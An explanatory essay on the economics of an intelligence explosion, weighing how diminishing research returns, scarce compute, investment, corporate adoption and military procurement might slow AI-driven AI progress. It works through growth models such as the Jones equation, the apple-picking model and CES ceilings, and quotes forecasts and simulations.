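# Can diminishing returns, investment, corporate adoption and military procurement slow an intelligence explosion?

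## The feedback loop and the constraints said to slow it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that many years of progress fit into a short time. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI helps with the research that makes AI better, the better AI helps more, and progress keeps speeding up even if nobody hires more researchers or buys more chips. Sceptics point to several things that could slow the loop: research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, experiments need chips, chips cost money, companies adopt new tools slowly, and armed forces take years to buy equipment. These constraints act on different processes, so slowing one process may not slow another.

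### How AI models improve

Developers can make a better AI model in roughly three ways. They can use more training compute, by running more chips or running the same chips for longer. They can improve the algorithms, which in this field include the model's design, the training method and the code that runs on the chips. Or they can improve the data, for instance by filtering poor text out of the training set or building new practice problems for the later stages of training.

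*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when a new method needs half the compute. According to the paper, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

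Research on algorithms is mostly a cycle of experiments. Someone has an idea, writes the code, trains a model to test it, reads the results and decides what to try next. AI now does much of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. Claude also runs experiments towards goals that people set, but people still choose most of the problems and judge which results to trust.

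In November 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.1 to 2.9 times), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate.

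### Good's argument, and the step it leaves out

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

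The premises establish that each machine can build a better successor, but not how much better the successor is or how long the work takes, and the conclusion depends on both. Suppose a laboratory has automated all of its research and never buys another chip. Its first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, after which the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the one before, the doubled workforce takes nine months to complete the second doubling, and the third takes thirteen and a half. Progress slows even though machines do all the research and each generation is better than the last.

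In a second laboratory, each doubling needs only one and a half times as much work as the one before. The second doubling takes four and a half months, the third a little under three and a half, and the infinite series adds up to 24 months. These sums assume that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, which is generous. No real laboratory would get infinitely many doublings, since something would run out first. But the second laboratory has an intelligence explosion while progress in the first slows down, even though both have automated everything.

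Cunningham and colleagues make the same point against Good: an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input slows the loop. They also distinguish being able to automate research from actually automating it, since slow diffusion or regulation could keep people in jobs that AI could already do at the same cost. They define an intelligence explosion more strictly than usual, requiring capabilities to go to infinity in finite time, as in the second laboratory. Most people use the phrase for a few decades of progress in a year or two.

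### Three loops

Good's machines improve by redesign, which in present-day terms is the software loop, where AI improves the algorithms that make AI better while the stock of chips stays the same. Anthropic runs a small version of this loop with each model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. A company that sped up its real training code this way could train a stronger model on chips it already owns, then use that model to look for the next speedup.

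In the economic loop, more capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. This loop can run before AI transforms the economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single growing company can buy more chips without raising their price much, so its own revenue can drive the loop while national output barely changes.

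In the industrial loop, AI and robots build factories, chips and more robots. The best-known description is *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in 2025 by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, superintelligent systems move into the physical economy with money and government support. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, describes the first steps in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The systems would start in existing car factories with human staff, and humanoid robot workers would be among their first products. Those robots could then help build the next factory.

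A loop's strength depends on how strongly each step affects the next. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If 1% more research labour brings 0.5% faster algorithmic progress, the elasticity is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its steps, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop.

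With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling research labour speeds up progress by only about 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies this to METR's finding. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If research labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must then speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes a similar point, arguing that the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast.

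### Where each constraint acts

Diminishing research returns act inside the software loop. Each doubling takes more work than the last, as in the two laboratories above. Speeding up research does not avoid this, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Cotra concludes that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, unless something else, such as the supply of compute, also starts growing faster.

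Scarce experimental compute also constrains the software loop. A thousand AI researchers can generate ideas quickly, but they test them all on the same chips. If ideas and experiments are complements, so that a shortage of one limits the use of the other, most of those ideas have to wait to be tested. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as one of two major obstacles, the other being the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. They respond to both by arguing that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them, and finish them sooner, as the software improves.

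That answer holds only if experiments get cheaper faster than the ones worth running get larger. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

People can be a scarce input too. When Claude began producing more code, Anthropic found that human review became a new bottleneck. The company expects compute to become the bottleneck if AI ever does all of the research. Progress would then be limited by how many chips were available and how efficiently AI used them.

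Investment and corporate adoption act mainly through the supply of chips, which puts them in the economic loop. If a bank takes three years to reorganise its back office around AI, it delays its payments to the AI company and the chips that those payments would have bought. The delay does nothing to slow the AI company's own researchers, who are probably using a better model than the bank can buy. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most of the money that the leading AI companies spend comes from outside investors rather than customers. Slow adoption may therefore not reduce chip purchases until it changes what investors expect.

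Military procurement, the process by which armed forces specify, fund, buy, test and field equipment, is even further removed from the research. It determines when a unit gets a new drone and how many drones a factory has orders to build. It can therefore slow the military use of AI, as well as the industrial loop in cases where military orders would have paid for the factories. But it has no obvious effect on an algorithm that a company tests in its own data centre.

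### Delays, lower rates and ceilings

A constraint can delay progress once, lower its rate or cap it. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, which makes a 243-fold gain after five years. A one-year interruption reduces the five-year gain to 81-fold, but growth resumes at the same rate afterward and the gain reaches 243-fold a year late. A lower rate does more harm in the long run. If efficiency doubles each year instead of tripling, the five-year gain is 32-fold and the shortfall widens every year. A ceiling stops the gain permanently at some level, such as 50-fold.

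A two-year trial before one type of missile enters service delays that missile. If every new version has to repeat the trial, the trials also slow the missiles' rate of improvement.

Human review of AI's work also slows progress without limiting how far it can go. Amdahl's law says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people must do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the job goes only ten times faster. Even at that speed, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

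A true ceiling needs a different mechanism, and Cunningham and colleagues describe several. Some algorithms are close to a natural limit. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already uses half of their capacity, it can improve by at most a factor of two. Or training might consist of two necessary processes that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, total efficiency only doubles. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates but then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process as well.

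Another possible limit is that some algorithmic advances help only in very large training runs. If all of them were like that, better software on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making models more capable. More chips would lift this limit. But the evidence for it comes from a period when developers were constantly scaling up compute and had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs. The limit may therefore come from the algorithms themselves or from what researchers chose to work on.

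A critic who names a constraint, then, still has to say which of these effects it has, and how large.

### Can the software loop run first?

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, sorts the sceptics' constraints into two groups. Bottlenecks to AI progress, such as compute, keep AI from becoming much more capable quickly. Bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory, keep capable AI from changing the economy quickly. Someone who takes both seriously expects a takeoff that lasts decades. AI becomes a little smarter and automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips make it a little smarter again.

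*AI 2027* rejects the first group, which makes the second much weaker. It estimates that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If the supply of chips were frozen and AI researchers made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, the half that comes from more compute would disappear, the other half would run at ten times its former speed, and overall progress would be five times as fast as before. The sceptics reply that algorithmic research needs compute for experiments. *AI 2027* accepts that this is partly right but argues that AI can still help in many small ways, for example by letting the same researchers think faster. These small gains compound, and in its modelling they lead to superintelligence in about a year.

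Nobody has to build a factory during that year, and no regulator or customer has to do anything. The companies might not release their new models, preferring to spend their resources on the next round of research. The year ends with superintelligent systems in data centres, in "a world which is otherwise unchanged". The bottlenecks to automation matter only after that, when the systems are far more capable than the gradual picture assumes. Alexander himself doubts that the industrial part would happen as quickly as it does in the scenario.

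Separating the two groups seems sound. Even Anthropic, which has an incentive to talk up its technology, expects that self-improving AI would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organise themselves.

But the argument also needs the software loop to produce systems that are good at more than software. Cunningham and colleagues treat a narrow acceleration as a serious possibility, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms and at other tasks with checkable answers while its broader, economically useful abilities lag for lack of data. Present systems look a little like this. Linch observes that the models of mid-2026 could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but could not independently run a successful medium-sized internet business. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow system might still discover a method of learning that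 makes it a broad one, but this adds a step to the argument.

The evidence for the one-year figure is weaker than the evidence for the separation. It consists of what Alexander calls "armchair attempts" to list ways intelligence could help when compute is fixed, and a survey in which most AI researchers said their work would go somewhat faster if they had many AI helpers but no extra compute. METR's later finding is better evidence that AI speeds up research, but it comes from a company whose compute was growing, so it cannot show what would happen if compute were fixed. Somewhat faster research would lead to an explosion only if each gain made the next one easier by more than the dwindling supply of easy discoveries made it harder.

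## Growth models of diminishing research returns

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation that can be used to model whether research speeds up faster than discoveries get harder to find. Rich countries had kept hiring more scientists without growing any faster, which Jones explained by arguing that each further gain in technology takes more research than the last. Most formal models of an intelligence explosion start from some version of his equation.

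### The Jones equation

Applied to AI software, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it improves per month. R is research effort, which can come from people, AI systems or both.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them run the same experiment or pursue the same idea. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

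The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements get to find, and any value above zero means diminishing research returns. At β = 0, improvements don't get harder to find, so a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every month. At β = 1, the same team adds the same absolute amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

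A laboratory can still keep software efficiency growing at a steady percentage rate by hiring. If its research effort grows at a constant rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is the return to research, r. Each time cumulative effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Cunningham and colleagues use the same relation to measure r, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Decades of smooth exponential progress are therefore compatible with almost any r, since progress may have been smooth only because laboratories kept hiring.

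In the two imaginary laboratories described earlier, λ is 1. The value of r is about 0.63 in the laboratory where each doubling took three times as much work as the last, and about 1.7 in the one where each took one and a half times as much.

### When software supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the software efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

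growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β (r < 1), the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress slows. If λ is larger than β (r > 1), the growth rate rises with A, and progress accelerates even without new chips or people. If they are equal (r = 1), the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

The time needed for each doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ), which is the same as 2^(β(1−r)). Take β = 1 and a first doubling that lasts six months. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. At r = 1.3 each takes 19% less time. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, then take anything from just over two years to fifteen:

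| Return to research (r) | Tenth doubling, β = 1 | All ten doublings, β = 1 | All ten doublings, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39 months | 182 months | 77 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| 1.3 | 4 weeks | 28 months | 48 months |

With r = 1.3 and β = 1, the infinite series of doublings takes 32 months in total. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic growth under transformative AI* calls this a "Type II" growth explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at any finite time.

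The last column of the table shows that r alone is not enough to predict when an explosion would happen. It keeps the same three values of r but sets β at 0.25, with λ reduced to match. Progress still slows when r is below one and accelerates when r is above one, but the spread between the cases shrinks from thirteen years to under two and a half. At r = 1.3, the infinite series now takes nearly ten years. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and β (or λ, given r) determines how quickly the pace changes.

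Letting R grow in proportion to A is also a strong assumption, since it requires AI to do every research task already. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes it. In that model, some tasks need a human, and better technology adds to research both by letting each chip do more AI research and by shrinking the share of tasks that need a human. Each effect has its own elasticity, so an advance that makes AI researchers cheaper but no more capable affects research differently from one that lets them take over more tasks. The model assumes both elasticities are constant at every level of technology, which is convenient but hard to verify.

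### From r to the strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues make the proportional assumption explicit by splitting it into two steps. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI contributes more research effort. Call the elasticity of capability to software efficiency *b*, and the elasticity of research effort to capability *a*. Elasticities along a loop multiply and separate loops add, so a 1% rise in A changes the speed of improvement by

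(1 − β) + λ × a × b per cent.

The term 1 − β is the direct effect of existing software on further discoveries. The second term is the loop through AI researchers. If the total is above one, improvement speeds up by more than 1% for each 1% gain, and there is self-sustaining acceleration. With a little algebra the condition becomes

r × a × b > 1.

The rule that r must be above one is therefore a special case, in which *a* times *b* equals one. If r is 1.3 but better software only partly carries through into research, with *a* times *b* at 0.6, the product of all three is 0.78 and progress fades. If r is 0.7 and *a* times *b* is 2, the product is 1.4 and progress accelerates. The second case is possible because better software can make AI researchers more able as well as more numerous. Capability has no natural unit, but changing the unit raises one elasticity and lowers the other by the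 same factor, so their product does not change.

In this version, AI helps by producing more research per unit of compute used to run it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, adds another route, in which an AI with better judgement picks more informative experiments and so makes more progress with the same experimental compute.

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that any of these elasticities stays constant, and they think some will probably change, so the condition could hold one year and fail the next. From a rough calibration, they estimate that the loop is currently below the threshold but getting stronger.

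### Narrow progress and growth spurts

The condition for acceleration covers only the narrow capability that improves algorithms, so algorithms could improve faster than AI's broader usefulness does. For broad capability to accelerate too, enough of the gain in software efficiency must keep carrying over to it. Suppose the total elasticity of the narrow loop is 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the carry-over to broad skills by 0.3%, perhaps because those skills need data that nobody has collected. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 leaves 0.9, which is below one, so growth in broad capability slows down while the algorithms improve faster and faster.

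Cunningham and colleagues expect a temporary acceleration, or growth spurt, when AI can improve only part of the training process. This spurt also ends because gains in that part do not carry over to the rest. AI is likely to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as speeding up the code that serves a finished model, than with work that takes more, such as a new model design that may fail only at full scale. If the part AI can improve uses 80% of the training compute and the rest stays as it is, the total gain cannot exceed fivefold.

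The acceleration ends long before that ceiling. As the improvable process becomes more efficient, it accounts for a smaller share of the total resources used, so a further 1% improvement in it raises total efficiency by less. If β is 0.5 and each 1% gain in total efficiency speeds up work on the improvable process by 1.4% through more capable AI, the loop starts well above its threshold. The acceleration is over by the time total efficiency has nearly doubled, with more than half of the possible gain still to come.

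The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern affects how to interpret news from AI companies. Several months in which each optimisation arrives sooner than the last could mean that an intelligence explosion is beginning, or only that AI is completing the part of the work it is good at. The two would look the same to anyone who didn't know which algorithms were improving.

### Loops through other research and the economy

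The models so far have a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a growing stock and several research sectors that help one another. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can run more software research.

Two sectors whose growth would fade separately can accelerate together if progress in each speeds up research in the other. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8%, and the same is true of chips and chip research. Growth in each sector would then fade on its own. But if a 1% improvement in either also speeds up research in the other by 0.3%, then when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth in both accelerates. With many sectors, these elasticities form a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest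 eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, is above one.

The economy adds another set of loops, because higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that chips and data accumulate in proportion to output. Their condition then no longer requires the strength of the software loop, r × *a* × *b*, to exceed one by itself. That strength is added to the strengths of the loops in which AI earns money to buy training compute, data, experimental compute and chips to run AI researchers, and the total must exceed one. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 therefore needs more than 0.3 from the other loops combined.

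Davidson and colleagues simulate such a network using recent trends in AI. If AI does all software research and just 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity (infinite growth) within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result as long as AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough.

The 5% suggests that debates about whether software can explode unaided may focus on the wrong threshold, since a software loop that falls somewhat short could get the rest from elsewhere. But that help comes only as fast as companies can build chip factories, connect power and sign sales contracts. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect them to be slower. Slow investment and adoption would hold back a software loop that needs the extra 0.3, though they would hardly affect one strong enough to run alone.

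A later version of the review by Trammell and Korinek also concludes that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth even without research. Automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it on its own.

### Apple-picking

All the models above represent the state of AI software with one number, or one number per sector, so they don't distinguish a doubling that came from a deep new idea from one that came from a hundred small fixes. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue that this distinction matters a lot when the researcher is an AI agent.

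They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. An agent picks much faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If *h* is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

h × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort),

with each kind of effort scaled by how quickly it finds apples. Agent effort appears only in the first term. However much a company spends on agents, the second term does not move.

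Say the agent can reach 40% of the tree, and people have already picked half the apples at every height. That leaves 20% of the original crop within the agent's reach and 30% above it. The agent quickly picks the 20%. To pick that many themselves, people would have had to do about three-quarters as much work as they had already done. A second agent, or a second run of the same one, then finds nothing to pick. People go back to work and pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per month as before.

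In Cunningham and Shetty's growth model, each new generation of AI models gives a company a one-time jump in progress but does not permanently raise the rate of progress. They sort most earlier growth models into those where AI makes human researchers faster and those where it supplies more researchers of human quality. In both kinds, a better AI raises the rate permanently. They estimate that an agent's contribution to a well-studied algorithm in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional labour, and running the agent twice did not double the contribution.

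Their best illustration is a public contest to train a small model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible, in which 77 successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method invented by people, alone took 21% off the time. Two patches from AI systems used standard tricks and took off around 1% each. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, and the other merged two operations on the chip. These examples come from one generation of agents, though, and the model implies that the next generation will be capable of more.

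Whether that climb can sustain itself depends on how densely the apples hang just above the present agent's head. Each apple improves the software, which makes the next agent taller and brings more apples within reach. Suppose every 1% of the crop adds 2% to the agent's height. The climb then accelerates if each extra 1% of height exposes more than 0.5% of the crop. A bare stretch just above the agent stalls the climb even if the top of the tree is full, and people would have to get past it before agents could take over again.

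In this model, human effort has a constant elasticity but agent effort has a declining one, which is a problem for the Jones equation. If the model is right about this, a value of r estimated from the record of human research can't be applied to a million agents.

The apple-picking model also makes simplifications. It leaves out the help that AI gives human researchers, which may be most of AI's contribution so far, and it assumes that nobody can tell in advance where improvements are likely to be found. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother than the one-time jumps in their model, because companies release AI models in quick succession and each human discovery tends to open up new small improvements for agents. If releases are frequent enough, a series of one-time jumps is hard to distinguish from a faster rate of progress.

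### Are λ and β constant?

A constant λ means that every doubling of the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how large the workforce already is. Enough researchers could therefore make any improvement in any length of time, however short. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A robot factory will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it adds to its team, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over.

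Trammell replaces research effort in the equation with whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that divides and recombines their work, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the general technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but it is slower. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth keep accelerating.

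AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a thousand copies can start with the same knowledge and share every experiment log, but they also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research would probably bring a technological explosion. In his model, however, an r above one, estimated from the historical record, no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below one still rules one out with fixed inputs.

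There is also a disagreement about β, which points in the opposite direction. In Jones-style models, rising research effort per doubling for one product is a sign that ideas in general are getting harder to find. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on rival theories of growth, points out that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may switch to a new one with plenty of room for improvement. Returns then diminish along every line of research but not for the economy as a whole, because it keeps starting new lines. The essay raises the concern that people who think about AI have relied too heavily on the Jones view, partly because of who happened to be interested in the subject.

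If AI researchers can keep switching to new methods, as they did when the easy gains from pretraining shrank and they turned to training models on reasoning problems, then a β measured on any one method overstates how quickly returns diminish across the field. The equation can't be used to determine whether they can, because both theories fit the same history of rising effort within each method.

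### Simulating the size of an explosion

An r above one means that progress accelerates, but does not indicate for how long. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to estimate the size of the acceleration. Its simulation begins when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. After that, the company gets no more chips and never pauses for people to check the work.

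The starting pace is based on a guess that this army immediately speeds up software research by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Software then improves according to the Jones equation, with an r between 0.4 and 3.6 and a median of 1.2. This r is already reduced to account for the fixed supply of experimental compute. Another parameter, for diminishing returns to parallel work, controls how quickly the pace changes.

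Finally, there is a ceiling on how far software can improve. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. From its median starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1 after one sixth of the doublings between the company and the ceiling. Progress then slows, though it may still be very fast by today's standards.

Forethought acknowledges that its estimate of the ceiling is mostly guesswork. A human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of perhaps 10^24 calculations, and training the first fully automated researcher might take 10^28, so efficiency could improve by four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as a person. AI could become more efficient still by learning from far more and far better data than any person sees, without the physical constraints of a brain. Forethought's ranges for these gains add up to 6 to 16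 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. By comparison, the 700-fold saving on matching GPT-2 since 2019 is a little under three orders of magnitude.

Forethought ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, software improvements alone produced more than three years of overall AI progress in one year, and in about 20% they produced more than ten. Half of recent overall progress has come from more compute, so producing three years of it through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement.

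The feedback loop has little net effect on the one-year figures. If AI gave research a single initial speed-up and the pace then stayed constant, six years of software progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least sixfold. Forethought's range for the initial speed-up is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and 60% of it lies above that threshold. The simulation, which includes the feedback, gives a similar 57% before rounding, because runs that accelerate and runs that fade roughly cancel out.

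The loop matters much more for the extreme outcomes. Three years of progress in four months happens in 41% of the simulation's runs, compared with about 21% if the pace were constant. Ten years in four months happens in 12% of runs, but would be impossible without acceleration because it requires a 60-fold speed-up. Someone who doubts that r is above one therefore has reason to sharply lower the chance of a very sudden explosion, but little reason to change the headline figure of 60%, which depends mainly on the initial speed-up.

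Before the full AI research workforce arrives, weaker systems will already have sped up research and used up some of the easy improvements. Forethought also modelled a gradual build-up and got broadly the same results, but says it does not put much faith in the specific numbers.

### What diminishing returns rule out

In the equation, research gets harder when β is above zero, which is true in every case considered here, including those where software efficiency goes to infinity. To show that the loop fades, a sceptic must also show that the difficulty grows faster than AI's contribution to research. With chips and revenue also growing, the difficulty has to outpace their contributions as well.

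Even that would not rule out a great deal of progress in a short time. The laboratory with r = 0.7 and β = 1 needed 182 months for ten doublings. If full automation makes its research eight times as fast from the first day, the ten doublings take 23 months, less than the 28 months needed by the laboratory with r = 1.3 and no such head start. By then diminishing returns have cancelled out the eightfold speedup, and the eleventh doubling takes six months, as long as the first would have taken without the speedup. In the laboratory with r = 1.3, the eleventh doubling takes about three weeks.

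## Models in which one scarce input limits research

The Jones equation combines all research effort into one number, R. AI research takes several inputs, including thinking (by people or AI systems), chips for experiments, and the weeks or months it takes to train a new model. Better software can multiply the amount of thinking very quickly. If the other inputs don't keep up, research may not accelerate even if r is above one.

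### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that the industries which improve most slowly tend to take up a growing share of the economy. A textile worker makes far more shirts in an hour than one did in 1900, but a nurse takes about as long as before to wash a patient. Hospitals must pay nurses enough to keep them from leaving for other jobs, so nursing becomes more expensive relative to shirts and takes up a larger share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Once shirts are a small part of the economy, making them even faster adds little to overall growth.

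Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the idea to AI. In their model, machines take over more of the economy's tasks every year. The tasks are complements, so growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate even as the share of tasks that people do approaches zero. In their simulation, the owners of the machines end up with only about a third of all income, because the automated goods have become so cheap.

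The same thing happens when research is automated. Automating some research tasks gives a one-time boost, after which the tasks still done by people limit progress. If automation continues, the same researchers work on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more of them. Growth is then faster but doesn't explode. Output becomes infinite in finite time only if machines do every research task and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

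Even that may not be enough if a law of nature limits some essential process. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, which became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved modestly and can't improve much more because of the second law of thermodynamics. A superintelligence could design a better power plant, but it would face the same limit.

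### Weak links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links" and try to estimate how much they matter. Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution. If companies use 0.5% more machines per worker when machines get 1% cheaper relative to workers, the elasticity is 0.5. The two inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

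Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They can't observe it directly, so they rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which they treat as an upper bound. Most of those estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share should have risen.

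With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth even if AI did a third of the economy's work (measured by its cost) infinitely well. With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation speeding up both production and research. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people have to keep even 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slower simulation, however, the economy looks the same for about 75 years whether people keep those tasks or everything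 is automated, so we can't tell from growth so far which case we are in.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a figure of 13% growth by 2040 for the modelers' fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than the modelers assume. The modelers' measure of past automation is also rough, since they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated each one in each decade.

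These results also describe national output, whereas the software loop can run without more nurses, power plants or kindergartens. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes a weak link that does apply to research, which is that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also argues that weak links may bring forward the dangers of AI while delaying its benefits. An AI that is superhuman only at software might be able to hack the financial system, even though it can't run an economy.

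### The ceiling on research speed

To apply the argument to an AI laboratory, economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

speed = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × T^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C is experimental compute and T is thinking. Both are set to 1 at the start, so research also starts at a speed of 1. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma). The weight w describes how scarce compute is at the start, when 1% more compute would speed up research by w%.

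Now let thinking grow without limit while compute stays at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so T^ρ shrinks towards zero as T grows. The second term disappears and leaves w^(1/ρ), which is the same as

ceiling = (1/w)^(σ/(1−σ)).

With equal weights, 1/w is 2. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so research can reach at most twice its starting speed. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a job that is half thinking and half waiting for chips, if only the thinking gets faster. At σ = 0.8 the exponent is 4, and the limit rises to 16 times the starting speed. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C × T, which has no upper limit.

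| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed with 10× the thinking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Measuring σ precisely enough to be useful is hard. With ten times as much thinking, research goes 2.7 times as fast if σ = 0.8 and 3.2 times as fast if σ = 1, and a noisy measurement could easily miss that difference. But if σ = 0.8, more thinking can't speed up research more than 16-fold, while if σ = 1 there is no limit.

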